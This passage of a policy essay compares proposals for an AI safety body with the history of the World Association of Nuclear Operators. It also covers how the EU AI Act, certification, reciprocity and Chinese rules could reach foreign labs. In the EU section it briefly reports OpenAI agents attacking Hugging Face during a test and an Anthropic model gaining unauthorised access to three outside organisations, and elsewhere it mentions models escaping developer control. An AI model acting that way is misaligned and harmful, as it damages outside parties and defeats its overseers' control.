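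Hassabis tries to meet these objections by giving open-source representatives seats on his proposed body's board. This would help them learn about new rules early and object in public, but closed labs could still outvote them. The choice of representatives matters too, because Nvidia, which sells chips, may want different things from Hugging Face, which distributes models, or a university researcher, who does neither. Open-source developers may trust the body more if most of the board comes from outside the industry, as Thomas proposes. Nvidia, Hugging Face and other members of the Open Secure AI Alliance have also drafted a confidential system for reporting AI security incidents and near misses, according to SiliconANGLE. A safety body could accept reports through that system instead of making open developers use one designed by their rivals.

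Hassabis would also exempt every model below the frontier, which would spare nearly all academics and hobbyists. But he wants the benchmarks that define the frontier to keep pace with AI's progress. If the threshold rises as fast as the best closed models improve, an open model six months behind may never reach it, however dangerous it becomes. Zhipu's model could be exempt in September even though it matched one that Anthropic had held back in April. The body should exempt models below a set level of danger, and raise that level only when defences have improved.

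Above that level, Hassabis would apply the same rules to open and closed models. But a closed lab that discovers a problem after release can repair or withdraw its model, and an open developer can't. This is a good argument for a stricter test before the weights become public, although open developers will see such a test as discrimination.

Staged release would preserve more of the benefits of openness than a ban. A developer could first offer the model only on its own servers, then give the weights to vetted researchers, and publish them only if nobody found a serious danger. Özcan and colleagues recommend this kind of tiered approach, in which a model becomes more open as the evidence for its safety improves. Researchers outside the vetted group would have to wait, and whoever did the vetting would have some power over them.

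Moonshot already does part of this, presumably for commercial reasons. It released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published the weights in November, which left enough time for a first round of tests. But testing can prevent harm only if someone can block the release of the weights when the results are bad, and no American safety body has that power over Moonshot.

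## How WANO drew in nuclear operators abroad after Chernobyl

Foreign firms sometimes join a safety body that has no power over them. Practically every nuclear operator has belonged to WANO, their worldwide body, from the start, though no treaty obliges them to join and WANO can't close a plant or revoke a licence in any country. WANO has had more trouble getting members to do what it asks than getting them to join.

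### The founding in Moscow

In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in what was then Soviet Ukraine, and radioactive material drifted across Europe. Western and Soviet experts soon began to talk. *THE OUTCOME OF THE ACCIDENT*, an account from the Western side, describes the head of the Soviet delegation and Lord Marshall, who chaired Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board, discussing a workshop on how people and machines work together, a meeting on decontamination, and joint medical work. The Soviet side accepted that the West had something to offer, and the West wanted to prevent another such accident.

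Governments were warier of each other. In March 1987, a team from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) toured Soviet plants, including two undamaged reactors at Chernobyl. The NRC's *Melting ice* recounts that the Soviet experts weren't eager to discuss formal cooperation and agreed only to more talks. In Washington, some officials suspected a trap, and military representatives strongly opposed the effort.

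The companies moved faster, according to Zack Pate, who led INPO and later WANO. In the NRC's *Commission Meeting with World Association of Nuclear Operators* (2002), he described how top executives from 29 countries met in Paris a little over a year after the accident, and nearly all of them agreed to form an international safety organisation. The idea doesn't seem to have come from one person. The NRC's chairman credited Pate and INPO with key roles, and Marshall became WANO's first chairman.

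On 15 May 1989, operators from 31 countries signed WANO's charter in Moscow. The Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms* reported that nearly all of the world's roughly 150 operating organisations attended. Marshall told them it was sad that "we have needed accidents to persuade us".

Soviet operators gained access to Western plants. Within two years, staff from every Soviet plant had visited the West, and Western staff had visited every Soviet plant, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Cooperation in Nuclear Power*. Many visits led to lasting partnerships between plants. Western operators gained a chance to help prevent a second Chernobyl, which would have threatened their own businesses. George Felgate, a later managing director of WANO, made the same argument about the world's operators that Rees had made about US utilities.

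WANO's founders didn't wait for a treaty, and waiting would have gained them little. The Convention on Nuclear Safety came into force only in 1996, ten years after Chernobyl. It requires countries to report on the safety of their plants and let other countries review the reports, but it relies on their common interest and has no sanctions. Because WANO was a club of companies, the two superpowers also didn't have to open their plants to each other's officials. Governments did not oppose the club, and Hansard (1989) records that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear agency, signed an agreement to exchange information with WANO three weeks after its founding.

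### What made it easy to join

WANO divided its work among regional centres in Atlanta, Paris, Tokyo and Moscow, with a small coordinating office in London. Each centre had its own board and sent three people to WANO's main board, so Soviet operators could deal mostly with colleagues in Moscow and still have a say in the whole organisation. At first each country had only one ordinary vote, which kept the United States, with its dozens of utilities, from outvoting everyone else.

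Operators didn't have to join the nearest WANO centre. Romania chose Atlanta because its plant used Canadian technology and the Canadians belonged to that centre. By 2002, four years after testing nuclear weapons within weeks of each other, India and Pakistan both belonged to the Atlanta and Tokyo centres.

The centres also made inspections less foreign by drawing many of the reviewers from the plant's own regional centre. Pate described a review of Loviisa, a Russian-designed plant in Finland, by a team of about 16. Nine came from the Moscow centre's members, four or five from elsewhere in Europe, two from the Atlanta centre and one from the Tokyo centre. They worked in Russian and wrote their final report in English. But a centre can fill a team with people from its own region, who may share the plant's bad habits. Pate wanted the London office to discourage this.

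Secrecy also attracted operators. Members share accident reports and inspection results in strict confidence, which WANO considers essential to honest discussion, according to World Nuclear News' *Two decades of WANO*. In June 2012 WANO's president, Vladimir Asmolov of the Russian operator Rosenergoatom, proposed publishing the inspection reports. The chairman, Jacques Regaldo, rejected the idea in an interview with the trade journalist Dalrymple, arguing that people speak differently when they know the public will hear. He also declined to share the results of a review of WANO's own offices, a refusal that is harder to justify.

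Joining WANO was inexpensive and brought few obligations. WANO was not a regulator, and its first members signed up to exchange information and visits, without any programme of inspections. Fees were only about 5% of what a typical utility paid for insurance, even after a large increase in 2011. Most operators also had their home markets largely to themselves in 1989, so a French company that helped a Soviet plant wasn't helping a rival take its customers. A nuclear operator therefore gave up much less by joining than a firm in the ten-firm case did, and it got useful advice in return, so WANO hardly needed a membership condition.

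### How reviews became an obligation

WANO modelled its peer reviews on INPO's inspections. The first took place in 1992 at Paks in Hungary, according to WANO. WANO ran two trial reviews in each region over two years, and the volunteer plants recommended the reviews to other members at general meetings. Demands on members then grew in stages.

| When WANO set the goal | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|
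| about 1995 | review half the world's plants by 2000 | 62% by 2000 |
| by 2002 | review every plant by 2005 | every plant by the end of 2009 |
| by 2002 | a WANO review of each plant every six years, and some outside review every three | replaced by the 2011 goal |
| 2011 | a WANO review every four years, with a follow-up visit after two | still the standard in 2018 |

The six-year goal left room for existing national programmes. US plants already had an INPO inspection every two years, so every third one could be a WANO review. The French operator EDF and the German utilities also got credit for reviews they ran themselves. This saved members from duplicate inspections, though a company that reviews its own plants may be too lenient.

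In 2002 Pate reported that 93% of plants had had a review or scheduled one, and he was confident of reaching the rest by 2005. The last of them took until 2009. In NucNet's *WANO peer review milestone a significant accomplishment*, Felgate said that every unit had signed up "voluntarily". WANO has not named the latecomers, so outsiders can't tell whether they objected to reviews or were just slow to arrange them.

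Fifteen months after WANO reached that milestone, a tsunami struck the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and three reactors melted down. WANO's reviewers had concentrated on how staff ran a plant and had not examined its design or site, which mattered most when the tsunami came over the sea wall. WANO maintained that the accident "was not a failure of WANO" but admitted to "gaps" in its work.

In October 2011 the members met in Shenzhen and voted unanimously for changes, as WANO (2015) recounts. Besides the four-year cycle, they agreed to:

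- add emergency preparedness and the management of severe accidents to the reviews;
- review each member's head office as well as its plants, with every member due to have had such a review by 2018;
- look at some aspects of plant design;
- apply sanctions to members that did not comply.

More frequent reviews required many more people. With about 200 plant sites in the world, a six-year cycle means roughly 33 reviews a year, while a four-year cycle means 50 reviews and 50 follow-up visits, although INPO and others do part of the work. WANO planned to grow from 170 staff in 2011 to nearly 400 in 2014.

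Dalrymple's article calls the reviews "mandatory", and *WANO Actions to Reinforce the Operators’ Safety Culture Worldwide* (Regaldo, 2014) describes membership as voluntary but subject to "strict obligations". Operators can still leave, but they are supposed to accept inspection while they remain members. Some might well have stayed away if the founders had demanded this in 1989. But by 2011 the operators had worked together for 22 years and had just seen one member's accident damage the whole industry.

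The members were less willing to let WANO judge their designs, and in 2013 Regaldo's team was still working out how far WANO should go in doing so. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safety seven years on* explains that WANO ended up using information about a plant's design to guide its reviews, without evaluating the design or recommending changes to it. A reviewer can therefore check whether staff are ready for a flood, but won't recommend that the owner build a higher flood wall.

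### When members fall short

If an operator ignores a review's findings, WANO sends people back to the plant, writes a special report and, as a last resort, confronts the company's board. The World Nuclear Association acknowledges that INPO has tighter sanctions, because INPO works with one national regulator under one legal system. There appears to be no public example of WANO expelling an operator, and its confidentiality rules could hide lesser penalties and outright refusals to accept a review.

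The best-documented confrontation was at Chernobyl, where Unit 3 kept producing electricity until December 2000. Early in Pate's chairmanship, which began in 1997, a review team found what he called "really troublesome situations" there. WANO's board asked the operator to give the IAEA a summary of the report, and the board also informed G7 safety officials. US Vice President Al Gore then wrote to Ukraine's president to encourage improvements.

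WANO could not order Ukraine to fix the reactor, but it could alert governments that had money and influence. It can't do this often, because operators would show reviewers less if they expected to be reported. Pate called the decision difficult and expected such cases to be rare.

Telling the national regulator is a less drastic step. WANO's rules let an operator share its report with the regulator, and Pate thought regulators who asked could generally see one. But he had also seen countries whose regulators lacked independence or authority. INPO could count on the NRC to shut Peach Bottom, while WANO can't count on the regulator in some countries, which may be where it most needs that support.

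Other members took part without doing everything WANO wanted. For years some reactors reported no incidents, although members as a whole reported several hundred a year. Regaldo said in 2013 that none of these "silent units" remained. Many members were also reluctant to be graded. INPO grades every US site, but in 2002 only about a quarter of the countries in WANO asked for grades.

Even a member that asks for a review can be slow to improve. British Energy, which generated a fifth of Britain's electricity, invited WANO to review its whole organisation in 2001. At WANO's 2003 meeting in Berlin, one of the company's managing directors told other members that the areas needing improvement were "just about everything", Nuclear Engineering International reported. A follow-up two years after the review found some progress, but he called the pace "unacceptably slow". The company, which was also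 close to insolvency, responded by bringing in outside experts, including some from WANO, and adding four people with nuclear experience to its board. WANO's then managing director, Sig Berg, could do little more about members that did not participate than tell the same meeting that "we should be concerned".

### Whether WANO made plants safer

No independent study appears to have measured WANO's effect on safety. The closest is Rollenhagen (2003), a paper on peer reviews written for LearnSafe, a European research project. It describes the reviews as "in many ways an ideal tool for improving performance" that still faces many challenges. It aimed to suggest refinements to the review process and didn't compare accident rates.

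WANO's success at recruiting makes its effect on safety harder to prove, because there are almost no outsiders to compare its members with. Researchers could test Responsible Care because most chemical firms stayed outside it.

WANO's own performance index combines several measures, such as unplanned losses of output and workers' exposure to radiation. Pate reported that the score for the lowest quarter of reactors improved from 42.5 in 1990 to 78.9 in 2001. He found that operators worked hard to raise their rank once they saw it, even though WANO only collected and shared the numbers. But the index grew from 373 reactors to 428, so the lowest quarter in 2001 was not the same group of plants. Regulators, new equipment and Western aid to eastern Europe must also have contributed to the improvement.

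The index can also mislead, because a plant can run reliably while a serious problem develops. In 2001 the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio produced 99.7% of its maximum output while corrosion was eating into the lid of its reactor vessel. Its staff had explained away years of warning signs. The plant's owner later admitted that its people had become arrogant because the plant performed so well.

Members also supply the data themselves. In May 2002 Pate told the NRC that WANO had found errors but no intentional misreporting. The next year, a speaker in Berlin listed recent "severe incidents", including falsified data at the Sellafield site in Britain and at TEPCO, the owner of Fukushima Daiichi. Those cases concerned inspection and quality records, and nobody has shown that they affected WANO's index, but they make it harder to rely on members' honesty alone.

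Participating in WANO does not prove that a plant is safe. Paks hosted WANO's first review, and its managers were active and conscientious members, but in April 2003 the plant badly damaged a batch of fuel while cleaning it. The event was rated 3 on the seven-level international scale. The chairman of WANO's Moscow centre concluded that the plant's layers of protection had "totally broken down".

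WANO told Nuclear Plant Journal (2018) that its members had made about 6,000 safety improvements because of Fukushima. Some, such as extra emergency generators, surely matter more than others, and the count doesn't measure how much the risk fell. Nobody can say how much safer WANO made plants, but it probably did make them safer, since it let operators keep learning from each other's mistakes.

### Recruiting operators before they have a reactor

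New plants are particularly dangerous because their staff have to switch from building a reactor to running one. The reactor that melted down at Three Mile Island was almost new, as was one ruined by an accident at Greifswald in East Germany.

WANO originally waited for new operators to apply once they had a project under way. Iran joined in March 2002, while it was building its Bushehr plant. Pate told the NRC that WANO had played no part in Iran's decision to build the plant or its choice of technology, and only wanted to help any country with a civilian plant run it safely. A WANO team inspected Bushehr in 2011, which would have been less likely if WANO had judged Iran's politics first.

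WANO now tries to reach newcomers much earlier. WANO's *Who are our members* describes a special category for companies planning their first nuclear plant, which can join while they are still seeking bids or a licence. They move to an ordinary category when they pour the first concrete for the nuclear part of the plant. Joining early lets them get advice before changes to their plans become expensive, and form ties with other operators before they have problems they might want to hide.

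Help then comes in several steps.

1. Experts visit during construction on what WANO calls New Unit Assistance missions, and WANO offers training that suits the company's needs.
2. About 18 months before the operator first loads fuel, a team reviews whether the organisation is getting ready to run the plant.
3. A few months before loading, another team carries out a pre-startup review.
4. Once the plant is running, it joins the regular cycle of reviews.

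WANO carried out the first pre-startup reviews in 2003, at two Ukrainian plants. In 2010 it set out to ensure that every new reactor had a thorough review by either WANO or the IAEA before starting, according to World Nuclear News' *Changes for international nuclear safety*. It opened an office in Hong Kong in 2012 to be near the many reactors under construction in China. WANO's *Pre-Operational Safety Reviews* (2025) gives operators guidance on preparing for both organisations' visits.

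In the eight years from 2015, WANO sent 159 assistance missions to 53 reactors that have since started up, an average of three each, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO urges early membership for SMR projects*. In the same article, WANO's chief executive, Naoki Chigusa, urged companies building small modular reactors to join early too. WANO now has more than 125 members with more than 460 reactors. When José Gago became chairman, about 60 more reactors were under construction and WANO was setting up a fifth regional centre in Shanghai, according to World Nuclear News' *WANO looks to build on achievements as nuclear capacity grows*.

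Newcomers often want to join. Regaldo recalled that Saudi officials pressed him for membership in 2013, before their country had chosen a type of reactor. A new operator has little experience of its own, and membership gives it access to the industry's for a modest fee. But only the national regulator, not WANO, can stop an operator from loading fuel after a bad pre-startup review.

### The war in Ukraine

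When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both countries' nuclear operators had been WANO members since its founding. Ukraine's plants had belonged to the Moscow centre since 1989. Nuclear Engineering International reported that a team of reviewers that included both Russians and Ukrainians had inspected Zaporizhzhia, Europe's largest nuclear plant, some time before the invasion. Russian forces seized the plant in early March.

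On 31 March 2022, WANO's board moved Energoatom, the Ukrainian state company that runs the country's working plants, to the Paris centre at the company's request. Interfax's *World Association of Nuclear Operators transfers all Ukrainian NPPs to Paris Center* (2022) lists the company's four plants, including Zaporizhzhia, with a total of 15 reactors. The closed Chornobyl plant (the Ukrainian spelling) is a separate member and received formal approval in July to move permanently. Chornobyl NPP's *ChNPP changes its affiliation to the WANO Paris Centre* (2022) explains that the invasion and Russia's seizure of the site had made it impossible to stay with the Moscow centre. The final reason for leaving was that the Moscow centre had issued no statement condemning Russia's actions.

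The regional centres had helped bring Soviet operators into WANO, and they later helped keep Ukrainian operators in it, because those operators could leave the Moscow centre without giving up their membership. With a single headquarters, WANO might have had to choose between Russia and Ukraine.

Keeping all operators in WANO did not stop one member, Rosenergoatom, from helping to take another member's plant at Zaporizhzhia. Rosenergoatom had supplied two of WANO's presidents. Ukraine told the IAEA that the company had sent specialists to the plant who demanded daily reports from its managers on confidential matters. In October 2022 President Putin decreed that the plant was under Russian control, which Ukraine rejected as illegal, and a Rosenergoatom subsidiary took over its management.

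WANO's board passed a resolution that month at a meeting in Prague. It appealed to "all parties" to make "every effort" to keep anyone from interfering with the operators' work, and promised that no member's plant would be isolated from the industry. According to World Nuclear News' *WANO resolution stresses unity in supporting Zaporizhzhia*, WANO's then chief executive, Ingemar Engkvist, said that it would normally schedule a review of the plant immediately, but could not send anyone until it was sure they would be safe. No such review seems to have followed.

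Some Ukrainians wanted WANO to do more. Energoatom's head, Petro Kotin, asked the Paris centre's board to help stop what he called Russian "nuclear terrorism". WANO could have expelled Rosenergoatom, but that would have cut its ties with the operator of Russia's own reactors and probably would not have got Russian troops out of Zaporizhzhia. The argument for keeping Rosenergoatom is the same as the one for inviting the Soviets in 1989, that outside visits make a dangerous plant safer, though it is weaker when the visitors can't get in.

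The war has disrupted reviews elsewhere in Ukraine too. In September 2025, staff at the South Ukraine plant, which Energoatom still controls, finished a self-assessment using WANO's method. According to Energoatom's *The SUNPP completes self-assessment using WANO methodology* (2025), international experts had been unable to visit since the pandemic and the invasion. Self-assessment keeps the staff in practice, but it lacks the outside reviewers who make a peer review valuable.

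All six reactors at Zaporizhzhia have been shut down for more than four years. World Nuclear News' *Russian regulator considers licence for Zaporizhzhia unit 3* (2026) reports that Russia's regulator has licensed three of them and was considering a fourth in November 2026. Even a reactor that is shut down needs electricity to cool its fuel. Later that month the plant lost its outside power and fell back on emergency generators for the 28th time since the invasion. World Nuclear News' *IAEA seeks fresh local ceasefire for Zaporizhzhia power line repairs* (2026) reports that the IAEA, which keeps staff at the site permanently, was trying to arrange a ninth local ceasefire so that workers could repair the power lines. This fell to the IAEA, an agency that answers to governments, because only the two armies could make it safe to reach the lines.

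## Binding AI labs in other countries

An American safety body has no authority over a lab in another country, much as the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) has none over a member's reactor. It could still influence the lab in three ways. American companies could refuse to offer models that the body hasn't approved, governments could accept one another's approvals, or the world's labs could form an association like WANO.

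Two imaginary labs, one in Hangzhou, China, and the other in Paris, will help to test these ideas. Each keeps its best model closed, runs it on its own servers, and sells access to businesses abroad.

### Approval as a condition of selling in America

Thomas's rule for foreign closed models would let American hosts, resellers and deployers offer only versions that the safety body had certified. He doesn't detail the procedure, but it might work like this for the Paris lab.

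1. An American cloud company wants to sell the Paris lab's model and asks the safety body to certify it.
2. The lab gives the body's testers access to the model, both with its safeguards and without them.
3. If the model passes, the cloud company can sell it and other businesses can build on it.
4. If the lab changes the model substantially, the cloud company needs a new certificate or has to stop selling it.

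The law would punish the American company for skipping a required step, so nobody would have to fine a lab in France. US securities law does something similar when it makes an American broker responsible for a foreign broker's trades.

The pressure on the lab depends on how much it earns in the United States. Suppose certification costs it $5 million a year. A lab that earns $40 million a year in profit from American businesses will pay, and one that earns $3 million will leave. Its departure protects its American customers but not the country as a whole, because the lab can keep training and using its models at home. A model that escaped its developer's control in Hangzhou could attack computers in Ohio even if no American company had ever sold it.

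The Hangzhou lab might also need its own government's permission to take part. According to *standardising application and innovative development of AI agents*, Chinese regulators blocked a foreign takeover of the AI agent company Manus and now treat such agents as strategically sensitive. They may not want American examiners to study the country's best models either. If they refused permission, the rule would in effect ban the lab's model, even though nobody had found it dangerous.

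China would have little basis for objecting to other countries applying their laws to foreign AI services, because its own 2023 rules on generative AI let its internet regulator have a foreign service blocked if it breaks Chinese law.

Thomas accepts that no blocking technique will stop a determined individual, who can sign up on the Hangzhou lab's website. Companies are easier to stop because they buy through contracts, keep records, and have lawyers who will ask whether the model has a certificate. App stores could stop some individuals by removing the lab's app. In January 2025, DeepSeek's app disappeared from Italian app stores and the country's privacy regulator ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, though people could still get around the block.

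Thomas would require foreign labs to follow the body's rules but give them no votes or board seats. He argues that foreign nationals can't get the security clearances needed for the most sensitive tests, and that Congress would never let a Chinese company vote on American rules or test the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos. He adds that foreign companies already list their shares on US exchanges under rules they didn't help write.

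This is convincing for the Hangzhou lab but less so for the Paris one. The need for clearances is a reason to keep foreign staff out of classified tests, but the body could still let the Paris lab vote on other matters, such as the format of incident reports. American subsidiaries of foreign banks belong to FINRA, so a foreign lab could perhaps join through an American subsidiary. Excluding every foreign lab would also support Aidan Gomez's complaint that the leading US labs are forming a cartel.

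### How the EU AI Act reaches foreign developers

The European Union's AI Act already binds foreign labs, although it doesn't require approval before release. It covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. If a developer excludes Europe but a European business builds the model into a product, that business counts as the model's provider under the European Commission's guidelines.

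A developer outside the EU must normally appoint an authorised representative in the EU before offering a model there. The representative checks that the developer has written the required documents, keeps copies for ten years, and answers questions from the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. If the representative believes the developer is breaking the rules, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. This gives regulators a contact inside the EU, but the representative doesn't run the model and can't switch it off.

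The duties took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. It can now inspect models, restrict their sale and fine their developers (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). Models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That is €300 million for a company with a turnover of €10 billion, and €15 million, or 15% of turnover, for a startup with a turnover of €100 million. The Paris lab would have to pay, because its bank accounts and staff are in the EU. The Hangzhou lab might have nothing in Europe to seize, so the Commission's main threat would be to shut it out of the market. Some companies stay out of parts of the market by choice. In 2024 Meta withheld its multimodal models, which handle images as well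 as text, from the EU because it found the rules unpredictable.

To help developers comply with the Act, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice in July 2025. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models. The law firm Paul, Weiss points out that the code creates no legal duties of its own. Companies that sign can follow the code to show that they comply with the Act, which reduces their paperwork.

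The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral (France), Aleph Alpha (Germany) and Cohere (Canada). xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. No major Chinese lab is on the list. Kroet (2025) reported 26 early signatories in August 2025, and it is unclear why the list is now shorter.

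A developer that doesn't sign the code has the same legal duties but must show in some other way that it meets them. In its guidelines, the Commission expects the developer to explain how its measures compare with the code, and warns that the developer may receive more requests for information. Signing therefore has some benefit, but probably not enough to persuade a company that objects to the code itself.

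### What the EU has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler infers that the office now expects foreign developers to have a representative and to have either signed the code or complied by other means. Mätzler's firm represents AI developers, so he has seen how the office works, but he has a commercial interest in developers taking these expectations seriously.

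More than 30 developers received requests, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Some concerned the safety of advanced models. Others concerned copyright and transparency, and were aimed particularly at companies that had skipped voluntary talks with the AI Office or had not published summaries of their training data. It isn't publicly clear whether any Chinese lab received a request.

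OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the code but still received questions, OpenAI about its agents' attack on Hugging Face and Anthropic about a model that had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the documents the two companies had volunteered did not satisfy the AI Office. According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission asked them in November how many incidents there had been, how these had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. By early December the Commission did not appear to have fined any developer or restricted any model under these powers.

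Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. It generally exempts testing before a model's release, and the attack on Hugging Face began in a test. The EU can demand answers from a company in San Francisco, but it may not be able to punish it for the most alarming thing its agents have done. An American law that applied only to models on sale would have the same gap.

The AI Office is also understaffed. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reported that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began. An open letter to EU leaders in November complained that the most demanding duties rely on developers' own declarations, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check them.

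### Accepting another government's approval

Separate testing in every country would be expensive. If ten countries each tested the same 20 models a year at $2 million a test, they would spend $400 million a year. With reciprocity, each country would test only its own labs' models and accept the others' approvals, and the total would fall to $40 million.

Google wants other governments to automatically accept any model verified by the FARO, the American body it proposes. It says this could let the body "set the global benchmark". The proposal doesn't spell out what the United States would accept in return, and allies would be very unlikely to agree to a one-way arrangement. Thomas thinks reciprocity is the best long-term answer and describes an arrangement in which acceptance runs both ways.

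Suppose that France approves the Paris lab's model and Washington has to decide whether to accept the result. American officials would need to believe four things:

- the French testers looked for the dangers that worry Americans;
- they tested the same version that the lab will sell in America;
- they could have rejected the model, even though the lab is a source of national pride;
- they will quickly tell Washington about any problem they find later.

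Aviation regulators have long had agreements to accept each other's safety approvals, and the Boeing 737 MAX shows how that trust can fail. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had let Boeing's own employees do much of the certification work, and Europe had largely relied on the American approval. After two crashes killed 346 people, the European regulator carried out its own review and let the aircraft fly again about two months later than the Americans did. Foreign regulators would start with less trust in AI approvals from a body that the labs fund than they had in the FAA's approvals.

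Nguyen and colleagues expect Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo to be reluctant to accept such a body as a judge of international standards, and they propose reserving seats on it for allied governments. This could work alongside Thomas's refusal to give foreign companies votes, since a French official could represent French interests without giving a Paris lab a say in rules for its competitors.

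The two sides' rules also differ in scope. CSIS found that Europe and the US states agree on the basics, such as publishing a safety framework and assessing risks. But the EU's rules cover more models and more kinds of harm, including large-scale manipulation and violations of people's rights. An American certificate that a model can't help build a biological weapon would leave out many of the risks the EU covers. Europe also has no approval to offer in return, because the AI Act doesn't require a model to pass a government test before release.

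Governments could start by accepting each other's test results, while each country still decides what to approve. British and American testers have already assessed a Chinese model together. OpenAI's *Keeping America out in front on AI* calls for the safety institutes of "democracies and like-minded nations" to share evaluations, which would cover a lab in Paris but not one in Hangzhou.

Reciprocity with China is much further off. Washington would have to trust Chinese tests of a company that Beijing wants to succeed, and Beijing would have to trust American tests of models that the Pentagon uses. The two governments do plan to exchange best practices for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). That could eventually help each side judge how reliable the other's tests are.

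Even among allies, a lab might move to whichever country had the easiest test, as shipowners register their ships in countries with lenient rules. Each government should therefore keep the right to retest a model and to stop accepting approvals from a country whose tests keep missing problems.

### China's own rules and commitments

China has many rules on AI but no single national law. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reported that China's planning agency said in November 2026 it would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law. The agency had made much the same promise in July.

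For now, China regulates AI companies through separate measures. The 2023 rules require companies to undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms for public chatbots that could influence opinion. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added an article on the safe development of AI. By August, the industry ministry had counted nearly 200 key AI standards, according to *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (闫, 2026).

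Chinese regulators enforce their rules. The law firm Merits & Tree's newsletter, *人工智能月刊* (2026), reports that the first phase of one campaign dealt with more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules and removed more than six million pieces of illegal information. But skill at removing forbidden content doesn't necessarily equip a regulator to judge whether a model could escape its developer's control.

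The safety standards that officials announced in November 2026 would come closer to addressing that problem. They are meant to cover AI systems from development to deployment, and press reports describe them as partly a response to the danger of losing control of AI. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) notes that the reports give no timetable. If the standards do cover development, they would apply to models that a lab uses only internally, which the EU's rules may not cover.

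Chinese labs have also made voluntary promises. Zhipu signed the Seoul commitments on frontier AI safety in 2024, alongside OpenAI, Google and other Western companies. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed domestic commitments that included testing their models for dangers and setting up safety teams. No outside body enforces either set, but Zhipu's signature shows that Chinese and American labs can agree to the same text.

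### Two proposals for a world body

In 2025 China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization, which any country can join. Merits & Tree report that a signing ceremony for its founding agreement took place in Shanghai in July 2026. That month China's planning agency also released an action plan for international cooperation. Lexis China's *Action Plan for AI Cooperation and Development Released* (2026) lists the plan's eight initiatives, which include cheaper access to computing power, sharing open-source software, joint standards and cooperation on safety. Poorer countries have good reason to welcome the plan, but it does little to persuade the Hangzhou lab to accept foreign inspectors, because nothing in it appears to depend on inspections.

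Also in July, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a US-led forum. It would set standards, analyse risks, and make AI available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules", according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Altman's forum would have a membership condition, which China's organisation seems to lack.

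The condition would put strong pressure on a country that depends on American models but little on a lab that builds its own. Chinese labs are only months behind American ones, so the Hangzhou lab would gain little from access to ChatGPT. The Paris lab competes with OpenAI and might lose customers if the forum made American models easier to get. Altman also can't guarantee access. In June 2026 the US government barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, and it could do the same to members of the forum.

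Leadership is another obstacle. In September, OpenAI called for Washington to lead work on global technical standards. ChinaTechNews' *OpenAI Calls for US to Lead Global AI Standards* (2026) asks whether Beijing would trust the United States to define them. Other countries are looking for an alternative to both powers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that Finland and Norway lead a group of 22 countries that wants an international body to monitor AI safety, and that the EU supports them.

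At their presidents' September summit, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents, according to Wu's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). By mid-November, neither government had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

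### Whether labs could form their own WANO

Nuclear operators founded WANO without waiting for a treaty, and AI labs could try the same. OpenAI has promised to work with other frontier labs on voluntary standards "with or without government support". Including Chinese labs such as those in Hangzhou would be much harder than bringing Soviet operators into WANO, because AI lacks most of the conditions that helped WANO recruit them in 1989.

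Nuclear operators had just lived through Chernobyl. AI has had frightening incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face, but none on that scale. Those incidents still led to talks among American labs and between the American and Chinese governments, so a modest beginning may not require a disaster.

Chernobyl also hurt every operator, because it made voters afraid of all reactors. An AI accident might likewise hurt every lab if it were bad enough to make governments restrict the whole industry. After a smaller accident at an American lab, customers can switch to another lab, and the Hangzhou lab could benefit.

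This is partly because AI labs compete for the same customers all over the world, while most nuclear operators sold electricity only at home. In the ten-firm case, competition for customers more than tripled the gain from leaving. Altman has argued that the industry needs to put competition aside to deal with safety (Oreskovic, 2026, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*), but showing a rival an unreleased model is harder than calling for cooperation.

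Secrecy was less of a problem for nuclear operators too. A visiting engineer could learn how a plant trained its night shift without learning anything that would help a competitor. An AI lab's most valuable secrets are its methods, and a visitor from another lab could remember a good idea and use it at their own. An association would therefore need its own full-time reviewers, who would have to wait a long time after leaving before they could work for a lab.

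The biggest difference from nuclear power is that an AI lab can't neatly separate its civilian work from military work. Countries could open a civilian power plant to foreigners and keep their weapons sites closed, which is how India and Pakistan could both belong to WANO. But a model that helps a bank fix its software may also help an army break into someone else's. While the June restriction on Anthropic's models was in force, a reviewer from the Paris lab could not legally have tested them. Zhipu is on the US Entity List, so American labs would need legal advice before discussing technical details with it.

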